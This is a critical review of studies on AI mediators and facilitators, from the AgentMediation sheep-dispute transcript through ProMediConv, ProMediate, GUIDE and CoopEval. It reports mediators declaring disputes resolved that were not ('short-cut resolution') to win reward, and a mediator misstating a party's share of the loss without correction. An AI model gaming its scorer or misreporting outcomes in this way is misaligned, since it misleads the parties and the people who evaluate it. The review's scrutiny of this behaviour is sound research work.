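More bargaining turns made little difference in a test on 100 cases using parties with no assigned style. Success and consensus rose slightly, while satisfaction and litigation risk hardly changed. These parties already settled most of their disputes within five rounds, so they had little room to improve. Extra time might matter more for a competing group, which this test didn't include.

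### Thirty-four dead sheep

The sample transcript that Chen and colleagues print covers a dispute over dead sheep, although they introduce it as a dispute over a game account. Jian, a farmer, was looking after a flock for Zhang, a neighbour, when the sheep ate corn outside the shed of a third villager, Jiang. The corn had chemicals on it, and 34 sheep worth more than 50,000 yuan died. Zhang sued Jian and Jiang. At the start of the session, Zhang demanded the full 50,000 yuan, Jian offered at most 10,000 and Jiang offered 1,000.

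The mediator used evaluative mediation, first proposing a split based on fault. It said Jian had supervised the sheep badly, Jiang had not secured the corn, and Zhang had dealt with the dead animals too slowly for anyone to verify the cause. It added that a court might put up to 70% of the blame on Jian and that enforcing a judgment could take one to two years.

In each round, the mediator then pointed out the remaining gap and suggested a figure inside it. When Zhang wanted 8,000 yuan from Jiang and Jiang offered 5,000, the mediator suggested 6,000. When they had moved to 7,000 and 6,000, it suggested 6,500, and they agreed in the fifth and last round. The table below shows how its proposals changed, in yuan. The last column is what remains of the 50,000 after the two payments.

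| Mediator's proposal | Jian pays | Jiang pays | Zhang's share, as the mediator stated it | What Zhang would actually lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25,000 | 15,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Second | 22,500 | 12,500 | Not stated | 15,000 |
| Third | 22,500 | 5,000 | 15% | 22,500 |
| Fourth | 22,500 | 6,000 | 15% | 21,500 |
| Final | 23,500 | 6,500 | 40% | 20,000 |

The third and fourth proposals are inconsistent. Bearing 15% of the loss would have cost Zhang 7,500 yuan, around a third of what those proposals would have left him with. Zhang repeated the 15% figure in his own offers, and the mediator never corrected him. It did state the total compensation each time, but the 40% share first appeared in the final proposal. That proposal also requires Jian to buy insurance before doing similar work again, although Jian had asked to leave that for later. The transcript ends before the parties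 vote.

Zhang's outcome looks worse compared with the mediator's first assessment. In the second round he accepted the division it had proposed, on the condition that Jiang mark hazardous materials in future, but he ended up bearing twice the loss that division would have given him. Jiang started with a very low offer, raised it in small steps and ended up paying less than half of what the mediator had first thought fair. The mediator shifted its argument from who was at fault to what Jiang could afford, relying only on Jiang's word. Holding firm had also helped B in the festival case.

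This is a single session, and the arithmetic may be better in others. In a broader check, legal experts wrote versions of 20 mediations, and experts compared these with simulated ones on 18 points. Most comparisons were ties, and the experts often preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal. The human versions had their largest lead on the mediator's awareness of fairness, where experts preferred them in five cases and the simulated versions in two. That difference is too small to prove much, but the sheep transcript suggests why it might be real.

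### No session without a mediator

Every condition in the study had a mediator, so the 82% success rate doesn't show that mediation works. The same parties might have settled just as often without a mediator. In the sheep case, Jian and Jiang were raising their offers in almost every round and might have reached a compromise with Zhang without help.

The closest test of the mediator's effect is an experiment on 100 cases that removed one stage at a time but kept the mediator in the bargaining throughout. The full process succeeded in 92% of cases. Success fell to 87% without the opening statements, 84% without the stage in which the mediator gathers facts and makes its first proposal, and 61% without the closing stage, in which the mediator writes the final proposal. A clear final text may well help parties commit, as the festival mediator's shared plan may have done. However, success means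 accepting the final proposal, so removing the stage that produces it may also have changed what the parties were voting on.

AgentMediation also varied the mediator's legal knowledge, but reported only whether the mediator found the right law, not whether parties settled more often. With a search tool that returned ten legal provisions, the DeepSeek-V3 mediator cited 36% of the provisions that human experts had listed, up from 30% without the tool.

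AgentMediation gives good evidence that the parties' instructions affect whether they settle under a mediator, but no evidence that the mediator makes them settle more often. A direct test of the mediator's effect would be easy to run. The same parties could bargain for five rounds on their own and then vote on the last offer, and a second group could do the same with a summariser.

### ProMediConv: scoring each move

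Later work has paid more attention to what the mediator does. For *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 972 cases from books on dispute mediation in China as dialogues, with instructions to keep the recorded facts and outcomes. At each turn, the mediator chooses one of eleven strategies and writes a message that applies it. "Perspective-taking", for instance, could mean reminding someone that the other party once helped them. "Strategic ambiguity" means playing down who was right so that nobody loses face.

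Another model labels each party's stance from 0 to 3. A party at 0 denies any responsibility, at 1 it admits some facts but won't take full responsibility, at 2 it accepts mediation and argues over details, and at 3 it explicitly accepts the solution. A new measure, Mean Attribute Difference (MAD), is each party's final stance minus its first, averaged over the parties in a case and then over all cases. If one party moves from 0 to 3 and the other from 1 to 2, the case scores 2.

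Wei and colleagues tested various models as mediators, most of them small and all old by the standards of late 2026. They also trained their own mediator, ProMediAgent, in which one small model picks the strategy and another writes the message. It was trained first on the dialogues and then in conversations with simulated parties, where a language model rewarded progress towards a resolution. A case counted as a success if the same kind of model judged it resolved within 20 turns.

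| Mediator | Success (%) | Average turns | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMediAgent's writer with random strategies | 67.69 | 12.64 | 0.77 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory, a legal model, at its best | 66.46 | 13.06 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with AI feedback | 76.70 | 12.06 | 1.09 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with a standard prompt | 85.17 | 10.67 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with AI feedback | 85.89 | 10.48 | 0.90 |
| ProMediAgent before practice | 76.92 | 11.64 | 0.97 |
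| ProMediAgent | 90.71 | 10.34 | 0.99 |

ProMediConv has no condition without a mediator either, but its first and last rows come closer to isolating the mediator's contribution than anything in AgentMediation. The same model wrote the messages in both rows, and choosing strategies well instead of at random raised success by 23 percentage points. So a mediator's choices can affect whether simulated parties settle. But random choice is a weak baseline, because it can produce moves that no sensible mediator would make and might be worse than having no mediator.

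Practice raised ProMediAgent's success rate by almost 14 points but barely changed MAD, from 0.97 to 0.99. Wei and colleagues attribute the small change in MAD to the reward, which took no account of the parties' stances. ProMediAgent may therefore have become better at producing endings that the scoring model rates as successful, without shifting the parties' stances much more than before.

The researchers found that mediators sometimes exploit the scorer in this way, which they call "short-cut resolution". In their example, Mr Li's cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog while she was walking it, and the cats bit and scratched her when she kicked at them. One mediator, ChatGPT with a planning prompt, announced after 12 turns that both sides had agreed to compromise, but Mr Li had accepted only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu still wanted her costs "covered fairly". ProMediAgent took 14 turns and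 got both to agree that Mr Li would pay part of the medical costs. Both sessions counted as successes with full reward, but the first scored 1.5 on MAD and the second 3.0.

MAD is thus a useful check on a mediator that declares a dispute resolved too early, and it seems to track human judgment fairly well. It had a correlation of 0.74 with eight experienced mediators' judgments of whether a case was resolved, although the rank correlation was lower (0.58) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

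The scale is a poor guide to outcome fairness because a mediator gets as much credit for persuading the injured person to take less as for persuading the cats' owner to pay. Mrs Qiu scored 0, the label for a party that denies any responsibility, when she began by asking for all of her medical costs. She scored 3 when she ended by accepting an unspecified part of them.

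## ProMediate: when a mediator should speak

The festival mediator reported after every round, and AgentMediation's mediator followed fixed stages, so neither had to decide when to speak. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) notes that in an open conversation, silence can let a discussion drift or escalate, while stepping into one that is going well can irritate people. *ProMediate* tests both when a mediator speaks and what it says. It also has a condition with no mediator, which AgentMediation lacked.

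### Six cases and three levels of difficulty

The cases come from training materials by Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, which typically take students two to three hours to complete. Each case has three to six parties and three to five issues, with a list of options for every issue. In one, six parties divide the water of a river basin in its third year of drought. In another, Hopkins, a health-care organisation with 750,000 patients, negotiates with the drug company PharmaCare over a new antidepressant, Profelice. They have to agree on the discount, the purchase volume, the marketing support, the drug's place on Hopkins's list of approved medicines and the length of the contract.

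Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 plays the parties. Each party starts with a ranking of the options, and some have a limit they will not cross. Before every turn, each party privately writes a few short thoughts, and the system rates its motivation to speak. The mediator decides first whether to take the turn. If it doesn't, the party with the highest rating speaks.

The difficulty level depends on the parties' attitude, not on the case. At the easy level they are either accommodating or avoiding, which here means sidestepping contentious topics and settling the easier ones first. At the medium level they have no assigned attitude, and at the hard level they compete. The researchers ran every case five times for each combination of attitude and mediator type, giving 30 conversations per combination.

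### The generic and the social mediator

The generic mediator is a general chat assistant with two short prompts. The first lists reasons to speak, such as a stalled conversation, confusion or drift from the goal, and includes advice to stay quiet when in doubt. The second is an instruction to write a friendly, helpful message that moves the group towards consensus.

The "socially intelligent" mediator looks for four kinds of trouble that the researchers took from mediation theory:

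- differences in perception, where parties understand an issue differently
- negative emotions, such as anger or distrust
- faulty reasoning or bias
- breakdowns in communication, such as repeating the same exchange

The mediator must name the parties and topics involved, then rate its inclination to intervene from 1 to 5. If the rating passes a threshold, it drafts three possible interventions, drawing on the facilitative, evaluative, transformative and problem-solving styles, and scores each against the problems it found. It writes the best one as a message of at most four sentences. Its prompt suggests speaking every five to seven turns.

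### How the testbed measures consensus and timing

After each message, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 records the speaker's position on every issue the message mentions and carries the old position forward on the rest. It then scores each pair of parties from 0 to 1 on each issue, averaging five components: shared goals, common understanding, acceptance of the terms, cooperative tone and a shared way of making decisions. The average over all pairs gives the group's agreement. Three measures build on it:

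- Consensus change = mean agreement over the last 10 turns − mean agreement over the first 10 turns.
- Response latency = the number of turns between a drop in agreement and the mediator's next message. A drop means that agreement falls by more than 0.1 within 10 turns. If the mediator never speaks, latency is infinite.
- Mediator effectiveness = slope of agreement over the five turns after an intervention − slope over the five turns before it, on the issue the mediator addressed.

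Only one of the score's five components concerns the terms, so a friendlier tone can raise the score even if the offers don't change. Like ProMediConv's MAD, the score rises by the same amount whichever side concedes.

### One intervention, step by step

The following exchange is invented, but it uses the Hopkins case and follows the social mediator's prompts. Lee, for Hopkins, wants a 6% discount during the first two quarters and no minimum purchase. Seymour, for PharmaCare, offers 4% and wants a minimum of $20 million. In turn 23, Seymour accuses Hopkins of wanting a discount on sales it may never make, and agreement on the issue falls from 0.45 to 0.30. Lee and Seymour repeat their offers in turns 24 and 25.

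The mediator notices the repetition and a difference in perception. Lee sees the minimum as a penalty if doctors are slow to prescribe Profelice, while Seymour sees a deal without one as a discount for nothing. The mediator considers asking each side what sales it expects, telling Lee that Hopkins has no sales history to support its demand, or proposing that the minimum start later. It picks the last option and speaks in turn 26: "You both seem worried that nobody knows how quickly doctors will switch. Could Hopkins have the 6% discount for two quarters with no minimum, and the $20 million minimum after that?"

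Lee accepts a minimum that starts later, and Seymour moves from 4% to 6%. The latency is three turns, from 23 to 26. Over the next five turns, agreement goes 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, a slope of 0.05 per turn. In the five turns before the intervention, it was 0.45, 0.45, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, a slope of −0.045. Effectiveness is the difference, 0.05 − (−0.045) = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points per turn. Averages in the experiments were far lower, from about 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points per turn.

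The measure is also biased toward mediators that speak just after a drop, because they may get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Lee and Seymour, for example, might have calmed down by themselves. Comparing whole conversations with and without a mediator avoids this problem.

### What mediation changed at each level

GPT-4.1 was the mediator in the main experiment. Consensus change is in percentage points.

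| Parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator | Latency, generic | Latency, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating (easy) | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 | 6.39 | 4.00 |
| Avoiding (easy) | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 | 25.56 | 5.69 |
| No assigned attitude (medium) | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 | 5.64 | 3.00 |
| Competing (hard) | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 | 15.98 | 3.71 |

The researchers emphasise the hard level, where the social mediator raised consensus change from 6.83 to 10.65 and the generic one made almost no difference. They conclude that frequent intervention helps competing parties more than cooperative ones. But the social mediator added about as much with accommodating parties (3.85 points) as it did on the hard level (3.82), although the gain was smaller relative to what accommodating parties achieved without a mediator.

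At the medium level, mediation had no effect. With avoiding parties, it made results worse, and the social mediator's loss of 4.24 points was larger than any of its gains. Averaged over the four rows, the social mediator raised results by about 0.9 points and the generic one lowered them by 0.5. The paper gives no margins of error with these averages, so differences of a few points could be partly due to chance.

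The researchers suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is already forming. The avoiding parties may also have had trouble because they make progress by leaving hard issues until later, while the general instructions for mediators include reminding the group of any issue it hasn't discussed. Raising hard issues early would lower the agreement score, but it might also stop the parties from signing a deal that leaves some issues unsettled. Checking how many issues each group had really settled would show which effect was stronger.

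The latency figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines latency in turns but prints it in seconds. The social mediator was faster in every row, which is the basis for the claim that it responded 77% faster at the hard level. *ProMediate* also credits it with "better-targeted interventions", but the paper's effectiveness measure gives little support for that. The generic mediator scored higher with accommodating parties (1.18 against 0.82), with parties that had no assigned attitude (2.01 against 0.25) and with competing parties (1.75 against 0.59). The social mediator may have spoken more often, with less effect each time.

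When the researchers compared different models as the social mediator in a single case, faster responses didn't bring greater consensus change. Claude Sonnet 4 responded fastest (2.36 seconds) and had the lowest consensus change (4.71), while OpenAI's o4-mini was slowest (5.47 seconds) and had the highest (9.34).

### Good interventions that did not raise agreement

GPT-4.1 also rated each intervention from 1 to 5 on how well it dealt with the four kinds of trouble. These ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with mediator effectiveness, and agreement often fell right after a highly rated message. The researchers say this is because competing parties reject even good suggestions, and because a skilled mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open before the parties can resolve it.

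Both are plausible, but weak measurement could produce the same result. Most ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The agreement score is also noisy. Human annotators agreed with it 91% of the time about which of two excerpts showed more agreement, but that is easier than following agreement from turn to turn. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, asked two experts to rate 1,844 short exchanges and found that *ProMediate*'s scoring method had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings. The *SoCRATES* method reached 0.82. It updates the score for an issue only when the parties are discussing that issue, so talk about the discount doesn't change the score for the contract length.

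### Prompt mediators and useful ones

Yun and colleagues used this scoring to test eight mediators on 40 disputes that had ended in deadlock three times out of three without one. They express the result as the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

Consensus gain = (S_med − S_unmed) / (1 − S_unmed) × 100

S_med and S_unmed are the final agreement scores with and without the mediator. If a dispute ends at 0.40 without a mediator and 0.60 with one, the gain is 0.20/0.60, or 33%. A negative value means the parties would have reached a higher agreement score without the mediator.

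The best mediator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4%. The two that reacted fastest to drops in agreement, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, averaged only 19.9% and 15.7%. Yun and colleagues found that both spoke too often without affecting the outcome. In business transactions, Qwen3-30B left the parties slightly further apart than no mediator (−7.9%).

The best moment to speak also depended on the dispute. With competing or emotional parties, interventions worked best early, before positions hardened. With a third party or a long history, they worked better late, when a summary could bring scattered points together. Neither a fixed rule such as "every five to seven turns" nor a rule to respond to every drop immediately can suit both kinds of dispute.

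Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues propose in *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate* that their measures be used as rewards in training, so that a mediator learns when to speak as well as what to say. A mediator rewarded for low latency could learn to interrupt constantly, and one rewarded for agreement could learn to steer the parties away from hard issues.

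### GUIDE: learning from earlier sessions

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, take their lessons from conversations between people. Their central agent is a facilitator for groups of three, and it works on three tasks:

- In the open discussion, the group debates a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, with no need to agree.
- In the negotiation, players A, B and C decide who forms a team and how to split real money. A and B can share $9, A and C $7, B and C $5, and all three together $10. The members then privately record the split, and if their records differ, nobody gets paid.
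- In the consensus task, the group chooses which charity receives $3. If it can't agree, the researchers draw one at random.

The researchers first wrote an expert prompt for each task and used them to facilitate 432 conversations among 144 groups. The learning system then wrote a single playbook of rules for all three tasks from scratch. The underlying model stayed the same.

In each of 30 cycles, one model reads a batch of transcripts along with the participants' ratings, comments and results, and extracts lessons. A second model uses these lessons to add, edit, merge or delete rules in the playbook. The new playbook and the previous one are then each used to decide what to do at sampled moments in other conversations, including whether to stay silent. A model judge picks the better decision without knowing which playbook produced it. Another model looks for repeated mistakes in the comparisons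 the new playbook lost and passes them on to the next cycle. The system also tracks which rules helped or hurt, and removes those that do harm or go unused.

Liu and colleagues had to correct the judge before any of this worked. Its first criteria agreed poorly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29) and led to a playbook rule that the facilitator should speak after a fixed number of turns, which no annotator had endorsed. They then had the judge classify the conversation's state, such as productive, confused or stalled, before evaluating either option, and agreement rose to 0.70.

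The final playbook has 53 rules, many of them about when not to speak. The facilitator stays silent during rapid exchanges, waits when one participant has just asked another a question, and doesn't recap what the group has already settled. When it does speak, it prefers asking one person a single question to suggesting numbers that might anchor the group. On 736 decisions from conversations outside the training set, the judge preferred the playbook to the expert prompts 61.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The figure was 66.9% where the expert facilitator had spoken and 56.0% where it had stayed silent.

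### The learned facilitator with new groups

Liu and colleagues then tried the playbook on 154 new groups.

| Measure | Expert prompts | Learned playbook | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator messages per conversation | 5.31 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| Friction and anger (1–5) | 1.60 | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Comfort speaking up (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Psychological safety (1–5) | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
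| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.202 |
| Agreed on a charity (%) | 88.2 | 83.8 | 0.27 |
| Agreed on a team in the negotiation (%) | 90.3 | 89.6 | 0.85 |
| Valid split of the money (%) | 84.6 | 76.8 | 0.11 |

People reported less friction with a facilitator that spoke about a quarter less, and this was the clearest gain. The other improvements in experience were tiny, and the difference in psychological safety, the main measure, narrowly missed statistical significance.

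All three agreement rates fell. None of the drops is statistically significant, but the eight-point fall in valid splits is large enough to matter if it is real. The playbook left out some practical reminders from the expert prompts, including the ten-minute limit and the rule that shares must be whole dollars. Without them, groups might have agreed on a team but failed to settle the exact shares. A facilitator that avoids recapping agreements could make this kind of coordination friction more likely.

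The two sets of groups took part in separate studies, so the comparison is not randomised. People in the second study also expected less from an AI facilitator before they started (3.93 against 4.10 out of 5). Afterwards, they rated its contribution to productivity 0.30 points lower, and their expectations may explain part of that gap.

Liu and colleagues also found that members of the same group gave more similar ratings under the learned playbook, especially on friction, which they describe as a more equitable experience. Similar ratings are weak evidence of fairness. Friction ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, so a lower average leaves less room for them to differ. Three people can also give the same rating to a split that leaves one of them with nothing.

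Neither study had groups without a facilitator, so it isn't clear whether people did better with the learned facilitator than they would have without one. The training method may also have favoured silence too much. The judge assessed one decision at a time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could not take account of how a long run of silence from the facilitator feels to participants.

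## CoopEval and a network mediator: parties that can refuse the central agent

The mediators in *ProMediate* and *SoCRATES* could only talk, so a party could accept a compromise and then ignore it. Game theorists use "mediator" for a third party that can also act. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that move for any player who delegates the decision, while the other players choose for themselves. In the version researchers have tried with language models, the mediator's plan is also public, so every player knows in advance what it will do for each possible number of delegating players.

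This kind of mediator is partly an arbitrator, because its move binds the players who delegate to it, but it has no power over the others. It doesn't need to read or write messages and can run on a short table of rules.

### How delegating can make cooperation pay

The prisoner's dilemma shows why such a mediator is useful. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, uses a version in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each instead of 2.

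Now suppose a mediator has a public plan. It will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. The table lists Player 1's points first, then Player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

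Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns a point more if the other player delegates too. If both delegate, neither can gain by pulling out, so cooperating through the mediator is a Nash equilibrium. But the mediator doesn't guarantee cooperation. Both players defecting is also an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone still gets only 1 point.

The plan works because the mediator defects when only one player delegates. If it cooperated in that case too, the other player could defect and take 3 points while the delegator got nothing. One of the sample prompts in *CoopEval* contains a mediator with this flaw.

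A mediator that only gives advice can't solve the dilemma, because defecting still gives a party a higher payoff whatever the mediator recommends. Advice can help parties who mainly need to coordinate. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe two companies choosing a message format for their negotiating agents. Each prefers a different format, but both lose 2 points if their choices don't match. If they match, the company that gets its favourite earns 5 and the other earns 3. A mediator can flip a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each company then earns 4 points on average, and neither has a reason to ignore the advice. The festival agents' choice between 12:30 and 1:00 was closer to this kind of problem, which may be one reason talk was enough there.

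Delegation can work in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediator that makes the outcome with the highest total payoff stable, as Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) explain in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Routing Mediators* describes a class of mediators that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable in many games, even if several players can pull out together.

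Players still need a reason to join. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the players, which were small learning programs, not language models. When they rewarded the mediator only for the total payoff, players sometimes refused to join, either because its aims differed from theirs or because they could exploit those who joined. Constraints that made joining worthwhile for each player fixed this. The mediator also had more power when players had to commit for several moves at a time.

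The threat to punish holdouts can hurt the delegating players too. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a gentler design, in which each player submits the move it would make alone and chooses whether the mediator may change it. The mediator looks for moves that raise the delegating players' total payoff without making any of them worse off. If two players in the dilemma both submit "defect" and delegate, it can switch both to "cooperate". If only one delegates, it would leave that player's "defect" in place.

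### Six models propose their own mediators

Tewolde and colleagues were the first to try this kind of mediation with language models. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to put 1 point each into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally, including those who paid nothing.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
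- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Newer models have since replaced them. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times.

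Each player first proposed a mediator by listing the move the mediator would make depending on how many players delegated to it. The players then marked every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Finally, they played the game once, and each player could delegate to the winning mediator or choose their own move. A player could therefore object to a mediator by withholding approval in the vote and again by refusing to delegate in the game.

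The study compared mediation with three alternatives. Under contracts, the players voted on a rule that attached payments to particular moves, and it took effect only if everyone signed. Under repetition, the same players played each other repeatedly. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. In a fuller version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

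The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 35.8 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 42.5 | 22.7 | Not calculated |
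| Reputation, simple record | 40.7 | 17.2 | 3.9 | 66.6 | 32.1 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 77.0 | 33.2 | 35.9 | 88.5 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| Mediation | 83.3 | 47.4 | 66.7 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 100.0 |
| Contracts | 84.3 | 87.6 | 71.0 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 99.9 |

CoopEval provides much stronger evidence than AgentMediation could that a central agent helps, because the same models also played the same games without one. Mediation raised the average from 7.2 to 69.5. It came close to contracts in three games and did slightly better than them in the trust game. Contracts' lead comes mostly from the public goods game.

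The results in the switching column reflect a population better suited to the mechanism, because models that scored badly lost their users. They don't show that a mixed group of models learned to cooperate. The average before switching is more useful to a designer who can't choose the other parties' models.

### Poor mediators and players that would not delegate

Some models wrote mediators that gave players no good reason to delegate. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, while Qwen3-30B's often did so in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

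The public goods game is harder because the mediator also needs a plan for when only two of the three players delegate. If all three delegate and the mediator contributes for all of them, each gets 1.5 points. If one player refuses and contributes nothing while the mediator still contributes for the other two, the holdout gets 2 points, more than by delegating, and the other two get 1 each. If the mediator instead stops contributing, everyone gets 1 point. That removes the reward for refusing, but it also lets one unreliable player end cooperation for the whole group.

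Even when a good proposal won the vote, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to that mediator. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts did better in mixed groups. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best move, then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". On the scale above, it averaged 24 points under mediation, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini versions averaged 76 to 87.

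The vote could filter out some bad designs, since only one sound proposal was needed. In most combinations of game and method, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. Mediation in the public goods game was one of the two exceptions.

### Who gains under mediators and contracts

Contracts can increase cooperation and still leave one party badly off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points each player gets from full cooperation. The margins of error are wide, especially for Claude (±0.62), but contracts allow such uneven payoffs because they move points between players. Under mediation in the same game, the lowest average was 1.06.

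The even outcomes under mediation are due in large part to the games' payoffs. All players receive the same amount when everyone cooperates, so a mediator that secures cooperation also secures an equal split. The models didn't seem to be aiming for equality. A language-model judge found that their reasoning mostly concerned their own points and the best response to the other players, and almost never expressed a wish to reduce inequality.

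In most negotiations, no outcome treats everyone alike, so a mediator can raise the total payoff while leaving someone worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two companies choosing agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a cheap model or a strong one, and the second company can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without a mediator, both choose the cheap model and the second company adds the tool.

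| | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Platform bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Both use strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

The ban gives the highest total, but the second company loses slightly and would refuse it if it could. Both companies would accept the plan in the last row, so a mediator that needed their consent could offer that plan instead. The right to refuse lowers the total by 0.33 points here, but neither company ends up worse off than without a mediator. The gains are uneven, at 0.01 for the first company and 0.33 for the second.

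Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can hurt a party that was doing well without it. They suggest requiring that nobody loses, or penalising large individual losses when choosing a plan. They also point out that a mediator's rules may harm outsiders, such as the company that makes a tool the rules ban. The parties' consent does not protect outsiders. For example, if both sellers in the traveller's dilemma delegate to a mediator that sets their prices at 5, they earn more and their customers pay more.

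### Tenants on a 5G network

In *CoopEval*, the players didn't negotiate in words, and the mediator followed a fixed table. *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025) uses language models for both the parties and the mediator. The parties are tenants, businesses that share one operator's 5G network and must agree on a single data rate from 0 to 100 megabits per second (Mbps). One tenant may want a low rate to save money, while another wants a high rate for better service.

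In each round, the tenants send a figure and a short reason, and the network operator's agent replies with a compromise. Each tenant then accepts it or makes a counter-proposal. The operator's agent is therefore a mediator in the strict sense, though the tenants' prompt encourages them to accept by describing the mediator as "a trusted entity" and including an instruction to reach a decision quickly.

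Before the talks, an algorithm uses the tenants' opening demands to calculate a range for the best rate. It assumes that a tenant's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the agreed rate and its demand. It also gives some weight to agreement among the tenants and to a target rate set by the operator. If all tenants are equally sensitive, the published formula settles at an average rate of

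x = (2αd + βt) / (2α + β)

where d is the average demand, t is the operator's target, α is how much the tenants mind missing their demands and β is the weight on the target. The published code starts with α = 7 and β = 0.5. With an average demand of 75 Mbps and a target of 50, the result is 74.1. The code then raises β as it runs, which pulls the result further towards the operator's target.

The algorithm repeats this calculation 100 times with slightly altered demands and turns the results into a 95% confidence interval, such as 55 to 65 Mbps. All the agents receive this range and must justify any offer outside it. More repetitions would narrow the interval, because it measures how precisely the algorithm has estimated its own average result, not which rates the tenants would consider fair.

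The researchers compared negotiations with and without the range. They measured error as the distance in Mbps from the best rate, and three people rated fairness from 0 to 5.

| Model | Error, no range | Error, range | Rounds, no range | Rounds, range | Fairness, no range | Fairness, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
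| Qwen2 72B | 12.0 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The range cut the error by a factor of at least eight for every model, and it kept working with up to 20 tenants. But the "best rate" seems to come from the same assumptions as the range, so the agents were scored partly on whether they followed a hint. The range didn't reliably speed up agreement, because two models needed fewer rounds with it, one needed more and three needed the same number.

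The fairness ratings rose for three models, stayed the same for two and fell for one. The raters came from the researchers' own lab and read 50 samples. They judged whether the agents were respectful, were unbiased and made balanced proposals, which is closer to procedural fairness than to outcome fairness. Nobody asked the tenants' agents, or the businesses they might represent, whether the agreed rate was fair.

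In a live demonstration, tenants that wanted 10, 50 and 100 Mbps settled on 51 Mbps. When the signal weakened, they changed their demands to 0, 20 and 20 Mbps and settled on 13 Mbps. Averaging the demands would have given almost the same deals, at 53.3 and 13.3 Mbps. Over the whole run, the system used 44% less radio capacity than a fixed rate of 55 Mbps, but part of the saving came from a period when the tenants agreed to switch the service off.

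Like the AgentMediation study, this one reports no negotiations without a mediator. The mediator's neutrality is also doubtful, because it works for the network operator and the operator's target helps set the range. A tenant can refuse a proposal but would have trouble spotting a bias already in the numbers it received.

### When parties can't refuse

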